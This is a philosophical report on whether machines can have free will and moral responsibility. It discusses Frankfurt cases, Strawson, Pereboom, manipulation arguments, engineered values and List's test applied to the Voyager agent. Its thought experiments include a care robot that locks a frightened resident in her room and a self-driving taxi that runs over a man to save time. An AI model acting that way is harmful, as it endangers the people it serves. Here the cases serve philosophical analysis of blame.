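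But people sometimes blame one another for things they didn't choose. Angela Smith gives the example of forgetting a close friend's birthday. Nobody chooses to forget, but the friend may reasonably feel hurt, because forgetting can show how little she matters to the person who forgot. Smith concludes that people can be responsible for whatever reflects their judgements about what matters. On this view, a program can't be blamed because it has no such judgements, not because it lacks control.

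### Jones and Black

This report has already used a version of Harry Frankfurt's 1969 example, with an accomplice and a necklace, to show why some compatibilists don't require alternatives. The original, which has two men called Jones and Black, matters here because it is an objection to step 4. Frankfurt doesn't specify the act, so here it will be the poisoning of a man called Smith.

1. Black wants Jones to poison Smith but would prefer not to get involved.
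2. Black is an excellent judge of what Jones is about to decide. If he sees that Jones is going to decide against it, he will interfere and make sure that Jones decides to do it and then does it.
3. Jones decides to poison Smith for reasons of his own and carries it out. Black does nothing.
4. Jones could not have avoided poisoning Smith, because Black would have stepped in.
5. Jones is as much to blame as he would have been if Black had never existed, since Black played no part in what happened.
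6. So a person can be to blame for something he could not have avoided.

The main reply, from Robert Kane, Widerker and others, is the same dilemma the accomplice faced about knowing in advance. If Black relies on a sign that guarantees the decision, incompatibilists will reject step 5, and if no sign guarantees it, they will reject step 4.

Frankfurt's defenders have tried to build an example without such a sign, and Alfred Mele and David Robb proposed one in 1998. Black starts a process in a man's brain that will make him decide to steal a car at a certain moment unless he decides to steal it on his own then. He does decide on his own, and nothing determines that he will. Black never has to predict what the man will decide. Critics doubt that this is coherent, because if the process blocks every other decision, it is hard to see what is still undetermined about the one he makes.

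Another reply is that Jones did have an alternative, because he could have shown the sign that would have made Black intervene. John Martin Fischer calls this a "flicker of freedom" and thinks it is too slight to matter. If the sign is something like an involuntary twitch, the fact that Jones could have twitched can hardly explain why he is to blame for murder.

Frankfurt's example also conflicts with the argument from "ought" implies "can". If Jones could not have refrained, then by step 3 of that argument it is false that he ought to have refrained, so he did nothing wrong, which is difficult to believe about a poisoner. Some of Frankfurt's defenders conclude that "ought" doesn't always imply "can". Others, such as Ishtiyaque Haji, say that a person can deserve blame for doing what he believes is wrong, even if it isn't actually wrong. Either answer weakens the case that moral agency requires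 alternatives.

If the example succeeds, blame does not require alternative possibilities, but it may still require source control. Jones is to blame because the decision came from his own reasons. If Black had interfered, the decision would have come from Black, and few people would hold Jones responsible for it.

Suppose the hospital adds a second program that, when a patient's life is at risk, would replace any recommendation to accept a refusal with one to try again. In the case of the frightened patient, the first program recommends trying again, so the second doesn't intervene. The nurse would have received that recommendation whatever the first program did. But if the first program deserved any credit for its recommendation, it would still deserve that credit with the unused second program in place.

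Frankfurt's example doesn't show that determinism is compatible with moral responsibility. Black removes Jones's alternatives without contributing to his decision, but if determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature remove his alternatives by producing his decision. So one can accept everything Frankfurt says about Jones and still hold that nobody is the source of an act that earlier events made inevitable. A critic of machine agency can argue the same way, but must then claim that the program's answer was not its own because of where its rule came from, not just that the program could have given no other answer.

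### Strawson on resentment

P. F. Strawson thought that philosophers who argue about determinism start in the wrong place. In *Freedom and Resentment*, a lecture published in 1962, he starts with what people feel when others treat them well or badly. If somebody treads on my hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I would resent him only for the contempt. Resentment, gratitude and forgiveness are among what Strawson calls reactive attitudes, which are responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show in their actions. We also feel indignation on behalf of others, and guilt about our own behaviour.

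Some excuses, such as that he didn't know or that somebody pushed him, show that resentment doesn't fit this occasion but leave the person open to it in general. Others suggest that resentment is the wrong response to this person, at least for now, because he is a small child or severely deranged. We then take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, and think about how to manage, treat or train him instead of arguing or quarrelling with him.

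Strawson argues that determinism gives us neither kind of excuse, because it doesn't show that nobody ever acts out of ill will or that everyone is deranged. He also thinks that human beings could not give up the reactive attitudes altogether. If they could, he thinks the choice would depend on whether life would be better without them, which a theory of physics can't settle.

This may seem too easy, since a practice can be universal and still unfair. A community might find it natural to resent women who speak in public. Strawson allows people to criticise particular responses from within the practice, but he denies that the practice as a whole needs external justification. His son, the philosopher Galen Strawson, objected that the worry about determinism is itself part of ordinary moral feeling. People who learn about a murderer's dreadful childhood often find their indignation fading, even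 though nobody has shown that he is deranged.

On Strawson's view, moral responsibility doesn't require free will in any sense that determinism could threaten. But this doesn't make the Andersons' program responsible. Resentment responds to ill will and indifference, and the program bears the patient no ill will when it gives a bad recommendation. Nor is it indifferent to him as a callous doctor would be, because it is incapable of concern. The sensible response is to fix the program, which is to take what Strawson calls the objective attitude toward it. Experiments on Robovie and other robots show that people do blame machines, but a Strawsonian can say that these reactions are out of place if they assume an attitude the machine doesn't have.

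A future machine might care about some patients and neglect others, and the neglected patients would then have grounds to resent it. Its engineers would not have to prove that its choices were undetermined, since we don't ask that of a human doctor.

### Pereboom on morality without desert

Derk Pereboom agrees with Strawson that morality can survive the discovery that determinism is true, but thinks that resentment would no longer be justified. He denies that human beings have the free will needed for "basic desert". In this sense, people deserve blame just because they knowingly did wrong, not because blaming them would have good effects. Pereboom argues that people lack the necessary control if earlier events determine their choices, and that randomness would not supply it. He accepts Frankfurt's conclusion about alternatives, so his objection concerns the source of our actions. He supports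 it with cases of manipulation.

Pereboom thinks most of morality doesn't depend on free will. Without it, cruelty would still be bad and kindness good. A man who beats his children would still have a reason to stop, and others would have reasons to stop him. Pereboom compares the detention of dangerous criminals with quarantine. A person with a deadly infection doesn't deserve to lose her liberty, but the state may confine her to protect others, as long as it does no more than necessary and tries to make her well. He also keeps a forward-looking form of blame, in which we can ask someone why he did what he did, expect him to acknowledge that it was wrong, and try to change how he will act in future.

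The difficult part is "ought". If "ought" implies "can", and determinism means the man could not have stopped, it seems false that he ought to have stopped, and so false that he acted wrongly. In *Living without Free Will* (2001), Pereboom answers that we could still call the man's behaviour bad. He later distinguished using "ought" to demand a particular act from using it to recommend what would be best. The recommendation can help the man do better next time, even if a demand about the past would be inappropriate. Critics think this concedes too much, since telling a violent father that he ought to have stopped sounds like more than a recommendation.

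If Pereboom is right that nobody has basic desert, machines' lack of it cannot explain why people are moral agents and machines are not. The explanation would have to be that people understand reasons, acknowledge faults and reform. The Andersons' program also does some of this, to a limited extent. A nurse can ask it for its reason, and its developers can add the case of the dead patient to its examples so that it finds a better rule. But it can't acknowledge a fault, because it doesn't represent its earlier recommendation as one.

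On this view, Himma's definition of a moral agent asks for too much if "free choices" means the kind that basic desert requires.

### A Kantian and a consequentialist

Behdadi and Munthe note that the philosophers Thomas Powers and Ryan Tonkens suggest that the case for a free will condition may depend on one's ethical theory, but that neither develops the idea. The Andersons' program illustrates it, because a Kantian and a consequentialist would judge the program differently.

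Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everybody the same price, including children who wouldn't notice if he cheated them, because honesty is good for business. Kant thinks the shopkeeper's conduct accords with duty but has no moral worth, because he doesn't act from duty. The Andersons cite this distinction in favour of machines that follow explicit principles. But a shopkeeper who acted from duty would do more than follow a principle he could state. He would accept it as binding because his own reason required it, and he could act on it even against all his inclinations.

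For Kant, a will is subject to moral requirements only if it is free, and freedom takes more than having the causes of one's actions inside oneself. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* he ridicules that weaker kind of freedom by comparing it to a turnspit's, a kitchen device that keeps roasting meat turning by itself once somebody has wound it up. He would surely have said the same about the program. Giving it Kantian rules wouldn't help. In a proposal by Powers that the Andersons describe, a machine would test whether everyone could follow a maxim and then classify actions as forbidden, permissible or obligatory. The machine would produce Kant's verdicts, but on his view it wouldn't be subject to moral requirements, because it wouldn't be free.

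An act utilitarian, who thinks the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone affected, has no such difficulty. The Andersons describe how a machine could apply the theory. For each person, it multiplies the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure, on a scale from 2 to −2, by its duration and its probability, and adds up the results. Suppose trying again would give the patient an intensity of 2 for ten days with a probability of 0.6, and would certainly annoy the nurse at an intensity of −1 for one day. The total is 12 − 1 = 11. If accepting the refusal would give the patient −2 for ten days with a probability of 0.5 and leave the nurse unaffected, the total is −10, so trying again is the right act.

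This calculation doesn't involve free will. Floridi and Sanders similarly say that a consequentialist could regard human beings as moral agents even if they were zombies without feelings or intentions, since they would still increase or reduce welfare. The theory does presuppose alternatives, because the right act is the best of those open to the agent, but an act can be open to a machine in the modest sense that the machine would do it if it selected that option. For a utilitarian, blame is just another act with consequences. The classical utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that the free will dispute had little bearing on what it is right to do, although he saw that it matters to anyone who believes in retribution.

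The Andersons' own theory instead follows W. D. Ross, who held that people have several duties, which can outweigh one another. Ross also separated the right act from the morally good motive. A man who repays a debt only because he fears a lawsuit has done what he ought, though not from a good motive. Ross supported this separation with the principle that "ought" implies "can". People can choose what to do, he argued, but can't produce a motive on demand, so duty concerns only the act. This gives the Andersons a better precedent than Kant for treating a right act separately from what produced it. However, Ross was writing about people, who can have duties in the first place.

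So a Kantian will require free will even for having duties, a Rossian may require it only for some things, and a utilitarian need not require it at all. Someone who argues that machines can't do wrong because they lack free will is therefore making an assumption about ethics as well as about machines.

### Which practices should include machines

Behdadi and Munthe think philosophers should stop asking what moral agency requires. They find that participants in the debate often use different concepts without noticing, and that the debate's answers give little guidance to people who have to live with advanced machines. They propose asking instead how far machines should take part in human practices that normally assume moral agency and responsibility, which nobody would need the term "moral agent" to discuss.

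Sven Nyholm suggests that machines could share agency and responsibility with the people they work with. John Sullins compares robots with dogs that people breed and train for particular tasks. For very advanced machines, Behdadi and Munthe prefer a comparison with children, whom adults hold increasingly responsible as they grow up.

Part of the attraction is that the answer can differ from one practice to another. The hospital can decide how to respond to the patient's death without a theory of moral agency. When it investigates, it makes sense to get the rule behind the recommendation from the program, and to include the program among the things that need correcting. An apology from the program would be empty, because it does not regret the death. If the family needs compensation, somebody with money has to pay it.

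Even so, whether to include a machine in a practice depends on what the practice is for, as with punishing a robot that learns. Gogoshin, in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, asks what praise and blame are good for, a question that arises whatever one thinks about free will. If blame is meant to give wrongdoers what they deserve, nobody can decide whether to include a machine without knowing what desert requires, which brings back the dispute about free will.

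The same difficulty arises if social benefits alone determine whom we hold responsible. Behdadi and Munthe ask whether we should then hold infants or people with severe intellectual disabilities responsible if doing so were useful. Most people would say no because it would be unfair. That answer relies on the idea that control matters in its own right, which a purely practical approach was supposed to leave aside.

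Behdadi and Munthe also recommend counting too many beings as moral agents rather than too few, since wrongly excluding a real agent seems worse to them than including a mere machine. That isn't obviously the safer mistake. If the hospital treats its program as the wrongdoer, the managers who bought it and the staff who stopped questioning it may escape attention, and the next patient may be worse off.

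Behdadi and Munthe also acknowledge what they call the demarcation problem. Any test that excludes machines from a practice may also exclude some people who belong in it, and any test that includes all those people may also admit machines that don't belong. Suppose we use the Andersons' test, which requires a participant to be able to justify its actions by citing a principle. The Andersons' program passes, but a woman who has lost most of her speech after a stroke may fail, even though she understands that she has hurt her daughter and is ashamed of it. Behdadi and Munthe say they are not sure how serious this problem is.

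## An agent built to someone else's plan: whether design rules out free will

Many people would see a decisive difference between the woman who has had a stroke and the Andersons' program, because somebody wrote the program. It recommends what its rule implies, and it has that rule because its makers chose the method and the examples. Critics of machine agency often conclude that the makers are the true source of whatever a machine does. For example, *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* places responsibility on the people who "delegate and design" and not on the artifact.

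This objection is that a machine built to someone else's plan isn't the source of its own actions. It could apply to a machine that had real alternatives, and even to one with beliefs and feelings. If it succeeds, better engineering can't give a machine free will, because the objection applies to anything engineered. But people also get much of their character from others, so anyone who makes the objection has to explain why a designer's influence rules out free will when a parent's doesn't.

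### Johnson on the intending to act

Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), starts from what she calls the traditional account of moral agency. On this account, behaviour counts as an action, and so is open to moral evaluation, only if five conditions hold:

1. The agent has internal mental states, such as beliefs and desires, and one of them is an "intending to act".
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
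3. The internal states cause the outward behaviour.
4. The behaviour has an effect on the world.
5. The effect falls on a moral patient, whom it can help or harm.

Johnson thinks computers can meet conditions 2 to 5 fairly easily. For example, a hospital computer might send a signal that turns off a patient's life support. An internal state of the computer causes the signal, and the signal harms the patient.

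Whether a computer can be a moral agent therefore depends on condition 1. Most of the debate concerns whether a computer's states are mental, but Johnson thinks a computer would fail the condition even if they were, because it would still lack an intending to act, which arises from an agent's freedom.

Johnson gives the example of two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires. Both think that a woman called Mary is about to do something reprehensible, want her to stop, and see a gun. John picks up the gun and shoots her, but Jack never forms the intention to stop her. Johnson attributes the difference to the men's freedom. She thinks human behaviour is partly non-deterministic and that morality depends on this.

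The example doesn't show that human behaviour is non-deterministic. Jack and John may share the same beliefs and desires about Mary but differ in other ways that might determine which of them shoots. Jack may be more timid, for example, or have slept better. To rule this out, Johnson would have to suppose that the men are alike in every respect, including the state of their brains, and that only John fires. But then nothing about John explains why he fired and Jack did not, and it is hard to see how the shooting was up to him.

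Some computer systems also seem non-deterministic, and Johnson considers whether this might make them free. She answers that we cannot know whether their indeterminism resembles ours in the way that matters morally. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks an unpredictable neural network must be free. But it doesn't support her conclusion that computers can never be independent moral agents, because it leaves open the possibility that their indeterminism does resemble ours in that way.

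Johnson also has an argument that doesn't depend on indeterminism. Like Hellström, she discusses a landmine, which in her example kills a child years after a battle. Nobody intended to kill that child, but the intentions of the designer and the soldiers explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. She compares it with a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and plants a worm in each. The program may learn which technique works best on which machine, until its designer no longer knows exactly what it does. But "it learns as it was programmed to learn", so Johnson thinks the designer, the program and the user act together. The designer's ignorance doesn't change this, although it makes releasing the program risky.

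She calls computers moral entities rather than neutral tools. Her reason is that designers build their intentions into a machine by making it respond to certain inputs in certain ways, so the machine itself is open to moral evaluation. She also thinks calling computers independent moral agents is dangerous because it draws attention away from the people who make them.

That is a good reason to keep examining the designers. However, whoever performs an action can still be an agent even if others contributed to it. An army recruits a young man, trains him, arms him and posts him at a checkpoint, where he shoots a driver. The army's intentions explain why he was there and how he knew how to fire, but he is still a moral agent. Johnson would answer that the soldier, unlike the program, formed an intending of his own. This answer depends on her claim about freedom, so the argument from design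 depends on that claim too.

### Bringsjord's robot

Selmer Bringsjord makes a more direct argument using PERI, a robot in his laboratory. PERI can hold a globe, which represents doing right, or drop it, which represents doing wrong. A program written by people determines which it does. Bringsjord considers adding a random element so that PERI could surprise its programmers, but then chance would determine the outcome and PERI would be no freer. He concludes that a programmed robot cannot have free will.

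Critics of libertarianism also use this dilemma against human freedom. John Sullins makes a similar reply to Bringsjord, arguing that culture, education and brain chemistry have shaped everyone's beliefs and goals, so a human being may have no more free will than PERI. He concludes that moral agency should not require such a demanding kind of free will.

Bringsjord could answer that people choose in a way that is neither determined nor random, for example by starting the action themselves, as libertarians hold. But then the globe would be irrelevant, because PERI's lack of freedom would follow from a theory about human beings and the claim that no machine fits it.

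### A child's genes and upbringing

Thomas Powers worked with Johnson on the account of agency she uses, but later reached a different conclusion. In *On the Moral Agency of Computers* (2013), he defines a moral agent as one that acts from its own reasons to harm or benefit a moral patient. He describes a computer that represents the location of a man called Jones, represents him as someone to kill, and kills him. One might defend the computer by saying that programmers gave it those representations and that it couldn't have done otherwise.

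Powers eventually answers by comparing computers to children. Parents supply a child's DNA, and her upbringing could be described as further instructions from outside, yet she comes to have her own beliefs and intentions and to act for moral reasons. He expects future computers to learn from experience too, so their blueprint will always influence what they do but not fully determine it.

This is a reasonable answer to the worry that a state with an outside cause can't belong to the machine. A woman who learned from her teacher that whales are mammals has that belief as fully as her teacher does. But Powers argues only that a computer could have intentional states of its own, not that it could have free will. A person can have her own beliefs and intentions without controlling what she does, as the kleptomaniac shows.

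Floridi and Sanders criticise the idea that a designer is the source of everything a program does. Teams write most software, and managers' decisions can matter as much as the programmers'. Teams also use ready-made components of uncertain origin and tools that generate code. Other people maintain the software for years, and once it is running it may adapt or interact with other programs in ways nobody foresaw. There may be no individual whose intention determines how it behaves.

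If so, no single programmer is the real author of a program's conduct, but it doesn't follow that the program is. A river doesn't choose its course, even though nobody planned it. Johnson could add that a plan made by two hundred people is still a plan. The team that built a hospital program meant it to advise on patients, even if no member foresaw its advice about a particular patient.

The comparison with children has a similar limit. It shows that people and machines both have characters that came from outside them. Someone confident that people are free can conclude that such an origin doesn't prevent freedom, while someone confident that PERI is not free can conclude that people aren't either. To decide between these conclusions, we need an independent account of what would make people free. If it is reasons-responsiveness, a machine could have it no matter who built it. But if freedom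 requires a power that neither genes nor upbringing can supply, the comparison gives no reason to think that machines or people have it.

A critic can also reject the comparison between engineers and parents. Ordinary parents don't select their child's genes, and the child may rebel against what they teach, whereas engineers can write down the character they want, test the result, and adjust it until it matches. The objection is then about control by another agent, not just about outside causes.

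### Diana's plan for Ernie

Philosophers have invented cases in which one agent controls another so completely that the effect of control should be easy to see. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, quote one that Alfred Mele published in 2006. A goddess called Diana lives in a deterministic universe and knows its laws and present state. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years, so she creates a zygote, or fertilised egg, in a woman called Mary, knowing that it will develop into a man called Ernie who will bring the event about.

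Mele doesn't say what Ernie does, so suppose he burns down a neighbour's barn. Diana never interferes after creating the zygote. Ernie grows up in the usual way, comes to hate his neighbour, thinks the matter over and decides to start the fire. He would have stopped if he had seen anybody inside. He is therefore at least as responsive to reasons as an ordinary arsonist. Still, many people think he isn't responsible, because he is carrying out Diana's plan.

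Opponents of compatibilism use the case in what philosophers call the manipulation argument:

1. Ernie does not burn the barn freely and is not responsible for burning it.
2. There is no difference relevant to freedom or responsibility between Ernie and an ordinary person in a deterministic universe.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe acts freely or is responsible.

A compatibilist has to reject (1) or (2). Michael McKenna calls rejecting (1) a hard-line reply and rejecting (2) a soft-line reply.

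Harry Frankfurt, who devised the example of Jones and Black, takes a hard line in most such cases. He thinks responsibility depends on what is going on in the agent's head around the time he acts, not on how it got there. On this view, Ernie is as responsible as anyone else with the same thoughts and desires. The view is simple and consistent, but it contradicts what many people feel about Ernie.

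Some hard-liners have tried to explain the feeling that Ernie isn't responsible by suggesting that we may be so struck by Diana's guilt that we overlook his. But Mele notes that Diana could be insane, and so not guilty of anything, and Ernie would hardly seem more responsible. John Martin Fischer suggests that we are noticing Ernie's lack of autonomy, which Fischer thinks responsibility doesn't require.

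Soft-liners accept that Ernie isn't responsible and look for a difference between him and an ordinary person. One proposal is that manipulation excuses people when it bypasses their capacity to control their own values. This works well for Sweet Sally, another of Mele's characters and one of the kindest people on earth. While she sleeps, psychologists replace her values with those of Chuck, a murderer. The next day she kills her neighbour. She thinks about what she is doing and approves of it, unlike the drugged man in Himma's example, who acts in a rage. The proposal still excuses her because the psychologists bypassed her control over her values, whereas Chuck deliberately made himself callous.

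The proposal doesn't help with Ernie, since he had no capacities to bypass when Diana made the zygote. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* compares him with Bernie, whose zygote formed in the ordinary way but who is otherwise exactly like him. If Ernie is less responsible than Bernie, it must be because somebody manipulated Ernie. *Manipulation cases in free will and moral responsibility, part 2* surveys views that explain Ernie's case this way.

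Such views fit the common reaction, but they imply that Ernie and Bernie could both burn barns for the same reasons, after the same childhood, and only one of them would fully deserve blame. That is hard to believe, since no examination of the two men would reveal which of them the goddess had made. In a variation on Sally's case, an electromagnetic storm rather than a manipulator changes a kind woman called Natalie overnight, and she too kills her neighbour. If Natalie isn't responsible either, something other than a manipulator must excuse her.

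Derk Pereboom's version of the argument is especially relevant to machines because it starts with an engineered agent and moves step by step to an ordinary one. In four stories, a man called Plum kills a woman called White. In the first, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish just before he decides. In the second, his makers have programmed him from the start to reason selfishly. In the third, he learned to reason that way in a selfish society, and in the fourth he is an ordinary man in a deterministic universe. Pereboom finds no relevant difference between any story and the next, so he concludes that if Plum isn't responsible in the first, he isn't responsible in the last.

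Powers reasons in the opposite direction, from the child, whose upbringing doesn't stop her being a moral agent, to the programmed computer. McKenna reverses Pereboom's argument in much the same way. He says an open-minded person should begin with the ordinary man and admit she doesn't know whether determinism excuses him. If the four stories are alike, she should be equally unsure about the man whose brain the neuroscientists control. So the similarity between engineering and upbringing doesn't settle which judgement to give up.

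### A robot trained to specification

Suppose a company specifies that its care-home robot must put residents' physical safety before their wishes, and trains the robot until it does. Three years later, the robot locks a frail woman in her room overnight so that she won't fall on the way to the kitchen. It can tell that she is terrified. Assume, for the sake of argument, that the robot has real beliefs and desires and responds to reasons. For instance, it would have opened the door if there had been a fire.

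The manipulation argument now runs:

1. The robot does not lock the door freely, because its makers trained its values to a specification.
2. There is no difference relevant to freedom between the robot and a person whose values came from her genes and upbringing.
3. So a person whose values came from her genes and upbringing does not act freely.

Anyone who thinks that people are free but the robot is not must reject (2). It isn't enough to say that the robot's program makes its behaviour deterministic, because human behaviour may be deterministic too.

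The most promising difference is the company's control over the robot, though it is weaker than Diana's control over Ernie. Diana chose a particular deed, whereas the company chose a value and may never have thought about locked doors. In this respect the robot is more like the daughter of anxious parents who taught her always to put safety first. But the company could test the robot in thousands of simulated care homes and keep adjusting it, which no parent can do with a child. A theory that excuses the robot because of its makers would have to say how detailed their plan must be. If the plan must include the particular deed, the objection would not apply to many designed robots.

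If bypassing is what matters, the robot's first training may be no worse than Ernie's creation, since there was no earlier character to override. But if the robot had learned to reflect on its values and had come to respect the residents' wishes, and the company then overwrote those values by retraining it without consulting it, the robot would be in Sally's position.

Building chance into the robot wouldn't remove the difficulty. De Marco and Cyr adapt another of Mele's cases, in which manipulators give a kind woman called Paru a murderer's values. Nothing then determines whether she will kill one neighbour, kill his twin or fall unconscious. She kills the first neighbour, and many people would still excuse her. Having alternatives doesn't seem to make Paru responsible, so manipulation cases can be a problem for some libertarians as well as for compatibilists.

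A hard-liner would ignore the specification and ask what the robot is like now. In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) take a similar approach to a self-driving taxi called Tesber. They compare it with a human driver, Travis, who cares only about profit. Travis finds a man lying in a narrow lane at night and drives over him because stopping would take time and nobody is watching. Tesber does the same in the same circumstances, also to maximise profit. They argue that Tesber's conduct, like Travis's, shows a lack of good will because both lack any desire for what is right or good.

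Somebody presumably gave Tesber its goal, but the comparison with Travis concerns what each driver cares about, not how the driver came to care about it. The fairly modest conclusion is that Tesber is blameworthy in the attributability sense, which makes it fitting to judge Tesber badly and disapprove of what it did. Someone can accept that and still think Tesber deserves no resentment or punishment. A critic can also deny that a taxi cares about anything, but that objection is about machine minds rather than design.

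### Hakli and Mäkelä on engineered values

Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), argue that design does matter. They notice that critics usually name a capacity that robots lack, and that roboticists answer by promising to build it. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore grant robots all the capacities usually in dispute, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on one's values. They argue that a robot with these capacities might still not be responsible, because responsibility also depends on how an agent acquired them.

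They rely on Mele's case of two philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Beth is equally talented but, after years of careful thought, values many other things more than her work. Their dean has Beth brainwashed so that she has Ann's values and none that compete with them. Beth now works as hard as Ann and approves of her new life when she reflects on it. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although they are now alike in every relevant psychological respect. If he is right, autonomy depends partly on an agent's history.

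Hakli and Mäkelä think engineering a robot is closer to what the dean did to Beth than to the way people normally acquire their values. They acknowledge the objection that genes and upbringing determine people too, but reply that not all outside influence undermines autonomy. The kind that does leaves the agent with what Mele calls compelled values, which come from other people or events and which she can't get rid of.

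Hakli and Mäkelä illustrate this with a soldier's son who takes his values from his tyrannical father and becomes a mercenary. After a few years he begins to doubt what he is doing, gives up nearly all his old commitments and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that a robot could do the same. Even a robot that learns needs an initial goal, or it would have no motive to learn. In reinforcement learning, this goal is the reward function, the formula that scores the robot's behaviour. They regard it as something like a desire. Everything the robot learns depends on this function, which it didn't choose and can't shed.

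Unlike Beth, who lost a way of life she had chosen, a new robot lost nothing when its makers gave it values. Mele anticipates this point by imagining a devil who creates an agent with values it can never shed. He calls these values compelled even though the agent had no earlier ones. Hakli and Mäkelä count robots among such agents.

The harder problem for Hakli and Mäkelä is that people also have attitudes they didn't choose and can't get rid of. A mother may be unable to stop caring whether her children live, and nobody thinks this makes her less responsible for feeding them. Hakli and Mäkelä can't say that the lack of an engineer makes her love different, because they accept Mele's view that compulsion need not come from an agent. Natural selection could therefore compel her as effectively as a programmer could. They would need to say that her love leaves most of her other values open to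 revision, while a robot's reward function governs everything it learns.

Not every robot fits that description, either. Engineers often use a reward only during training, and the finished system acts on the dispositions that training produced. The reward is then more like natural selection than like a desire. Natural selection favoured people who had children, but many people don't want any. The care robot might likewise have learned to care about safety without caring about its old scores. Whether it could give up its concern for safety would depend on the particular robot, and its makers could try to find out by giving it good reasons to change its mind.

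Hakli and Mäkelä say they aim to support a common intuition, not to settle whether robots can be responsible. In a later paper, *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), they argue more firmly that robots cannot have the autonomy responsibility requires because robots are products of engineering. They also argue that if robots can't be moral agents, they can't share responsibility as members of a group with human beings. This conflicts with Hellström's suggestion that a robot might share responsibility with its commander.

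The argument from compelled values applies even if a robot has no single designer, so it avoids the difficulty that Floridi and Sanders raise. But if compulsion is what matters, design alone doesn't rule out free will. A builder would have to make a robot that could revise its values as thoroughly as the mercenary does. This would be difficult because the robot's first reasons for revising anything would also come from the builder. A child's first reasons also come from outside her, though, and most people think she can still grow up to be autonomous.

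### Gudmunsen on moral reasons and autonomy

In the University of Leeds doctoral thesis *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) aims to show that artificial moral agents are possible. On this account, moral agents must be intentional, responsive to moral reasons and autonomous, but they need not be conscious. Gudmunsen nevertheless argues that artificial agents normally fail to meet these requirements.

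Autonomy and responsiveness to moral reasons would be hard to build into the same machine. Suppose the care robot's makers correct its values after the night with the locked door by training it on thousands of cases in which experienced nurses have judged when a resident's wishes should come first. The robot now gives the right answers, even in new cases, but it does so because it has absorbed the nurses' judgement. If the makers instead leave it to form a view by itself, the view will be more its own, but they will have no assurance that it responds to moral reasons at all, and it might choose to keep residents frightened because they are easier to look after.

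In *The Moral Decision Machine* (2025), Gudmunsen describes an imaginary machine that responds to moral reasons as competently as humans do, as a counterexample to the claim that no artificial agent could. But the machine does this only by deferring to other people, and Gudmunsen thinks there are good reasons to doubt that a responsible moral agent can rely on deference in this way. The doubt is ultimately about authenticity, since the machine's moral judgements are not really its own. Gudmunsen leaves open whether this objection succeeds.

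Deferring to others can be responsible, as when a new nurse asks a more experienced colleague whether to restrain a confused patient. But if she asked about every moral question all her life and never understood the answers, her colleague would be the source of her judgements, even though she had decided to ask. Children begin by deferring to their parents about almost everything, and they learn to judge for themselves partly by finding cases where their parents seem wrong. The care robot would have to do something similar, for instance by noticing a case where the nurses were wrong and giving a reason that they came to accept.

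## A language-model agent in Minecraft: whether software can pass a test for free will

Nobody has built the care robot, but software that chooses its own tasks already exists. Voyager, which American researchers released in 2023, plays the video game Minecraft, where players gather materials such as wood and stone, make tools from them and explore. It relies on GPT-4, a large language model, which has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. In 2025 the Finnish philosopher Frank Martela used a test by another philosopher, Christian List, to argue that Voyager has a kind of free will.

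### List's three conditions

List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes that something has free will if and only if:

1. it is an intentional agent, meaning that it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires,
2. it sometimes has alternative possibilities to choose from, and
3. it has causal control over its actions, meaning that its own intentional states make the difference to what it does.

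List takes these conditions from the way we judge each other. A court treats a planned crime as a free act, but not harm done by a sleepwalker. Judges don't ask whether the accused could have broken the laws of nature, or whether she controlled everything that formed her character, and List doesn't require these powers either.

He explains the third condition with the example of raising his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. His intention makes the difference if he would not have raised his arm without it, and would still have raised his arm with it in similar circumstances, such as sitting in another chair. A particular pattern of firing neurons carried out the intention, but a slightly different pattern would also have raised his arm, so the intention explains the vote better than that particular pattern does.

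Compatibilists disagree about the second condition, since some follow Frankfurt in thinking that free will doesn't require alternatives. Dennett gave the example of Martin Luther, who supposedly told his accusers "Here I stand; I can do no other" and yet seems to have acted freely. List thinks Luther could have renounced his views, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't willing to do.

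List tests whether a system meets the conditions by using the method that Dennett applied to Deep Blue and HAL. If we can explain what the system does well by treating it as an agent that makes choices, we have reason to think that it is one. List adds that when we explain behavior this way, we always assume that the agent had alternatives. For example, a political scientist who cites a woman's preferences to explain why she voted for one party assumes that she could have voted for another.

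### Choices in a deterministic computer

List argues that what is possible for a system depends on the level at which we describe it. He uses this to answer the objection that a computer never has alternatives, because its present state fixes what it does next.

Suppose Voyager's character is hungry and standing beside a river with a fishing rod, and a pig is nearby. This describes Voyager as an agent, in terms of what it needs and what it has noticed. A vast number of detailed computer states fit this description, but for simplicity suppose there are only four, A, B, C and D. The program is deterministic, so each state has only one possible outcome. A, B and C lead to fishing, and D leads to hunting the pig.

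If the computer is in state D, Voyager can only hunt the pig. But if we consider only that Voyager is hungry and has noticed the river and the pig, both outcomes are possible. List thinks only the second kind of possibility matters to free will, because we explain what agents do at that level. The same would be true of a hungry woman reading a menu, even if her brain were deterministic.

In *Artificial Free Will*, Delarivière defends a related idea using an example from Dennett and Christopher Taylor. A golfer called Austin misses a putt and says he could have holed it. He means that the ball would have gone in if something small, such as the strength of the wind, had been different, not that it would have gone in under exactly the same conditions. On this interpretation, Voyager could have hunted the pig because it would have done so in a situation very similar to the actual one.

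Having more than one possible outcome is not enough for choice. A tossed coin, if we describe it only as spinning in the air, could land either way, but it doesn't choose. List can reply that the coin fails his first condition, since nobody explains how a coin lands by appealing to what it wants.

It is harder to say what makes Voyager fish. Its beliefs and desires are the same in all four states, so its reasons don't explain why it fishes in state C but hunts in state D. Johnson's example of John and Jack raises a similar difficulty, since both have the same beliefs and desires about Mary but only one of them shoots her.

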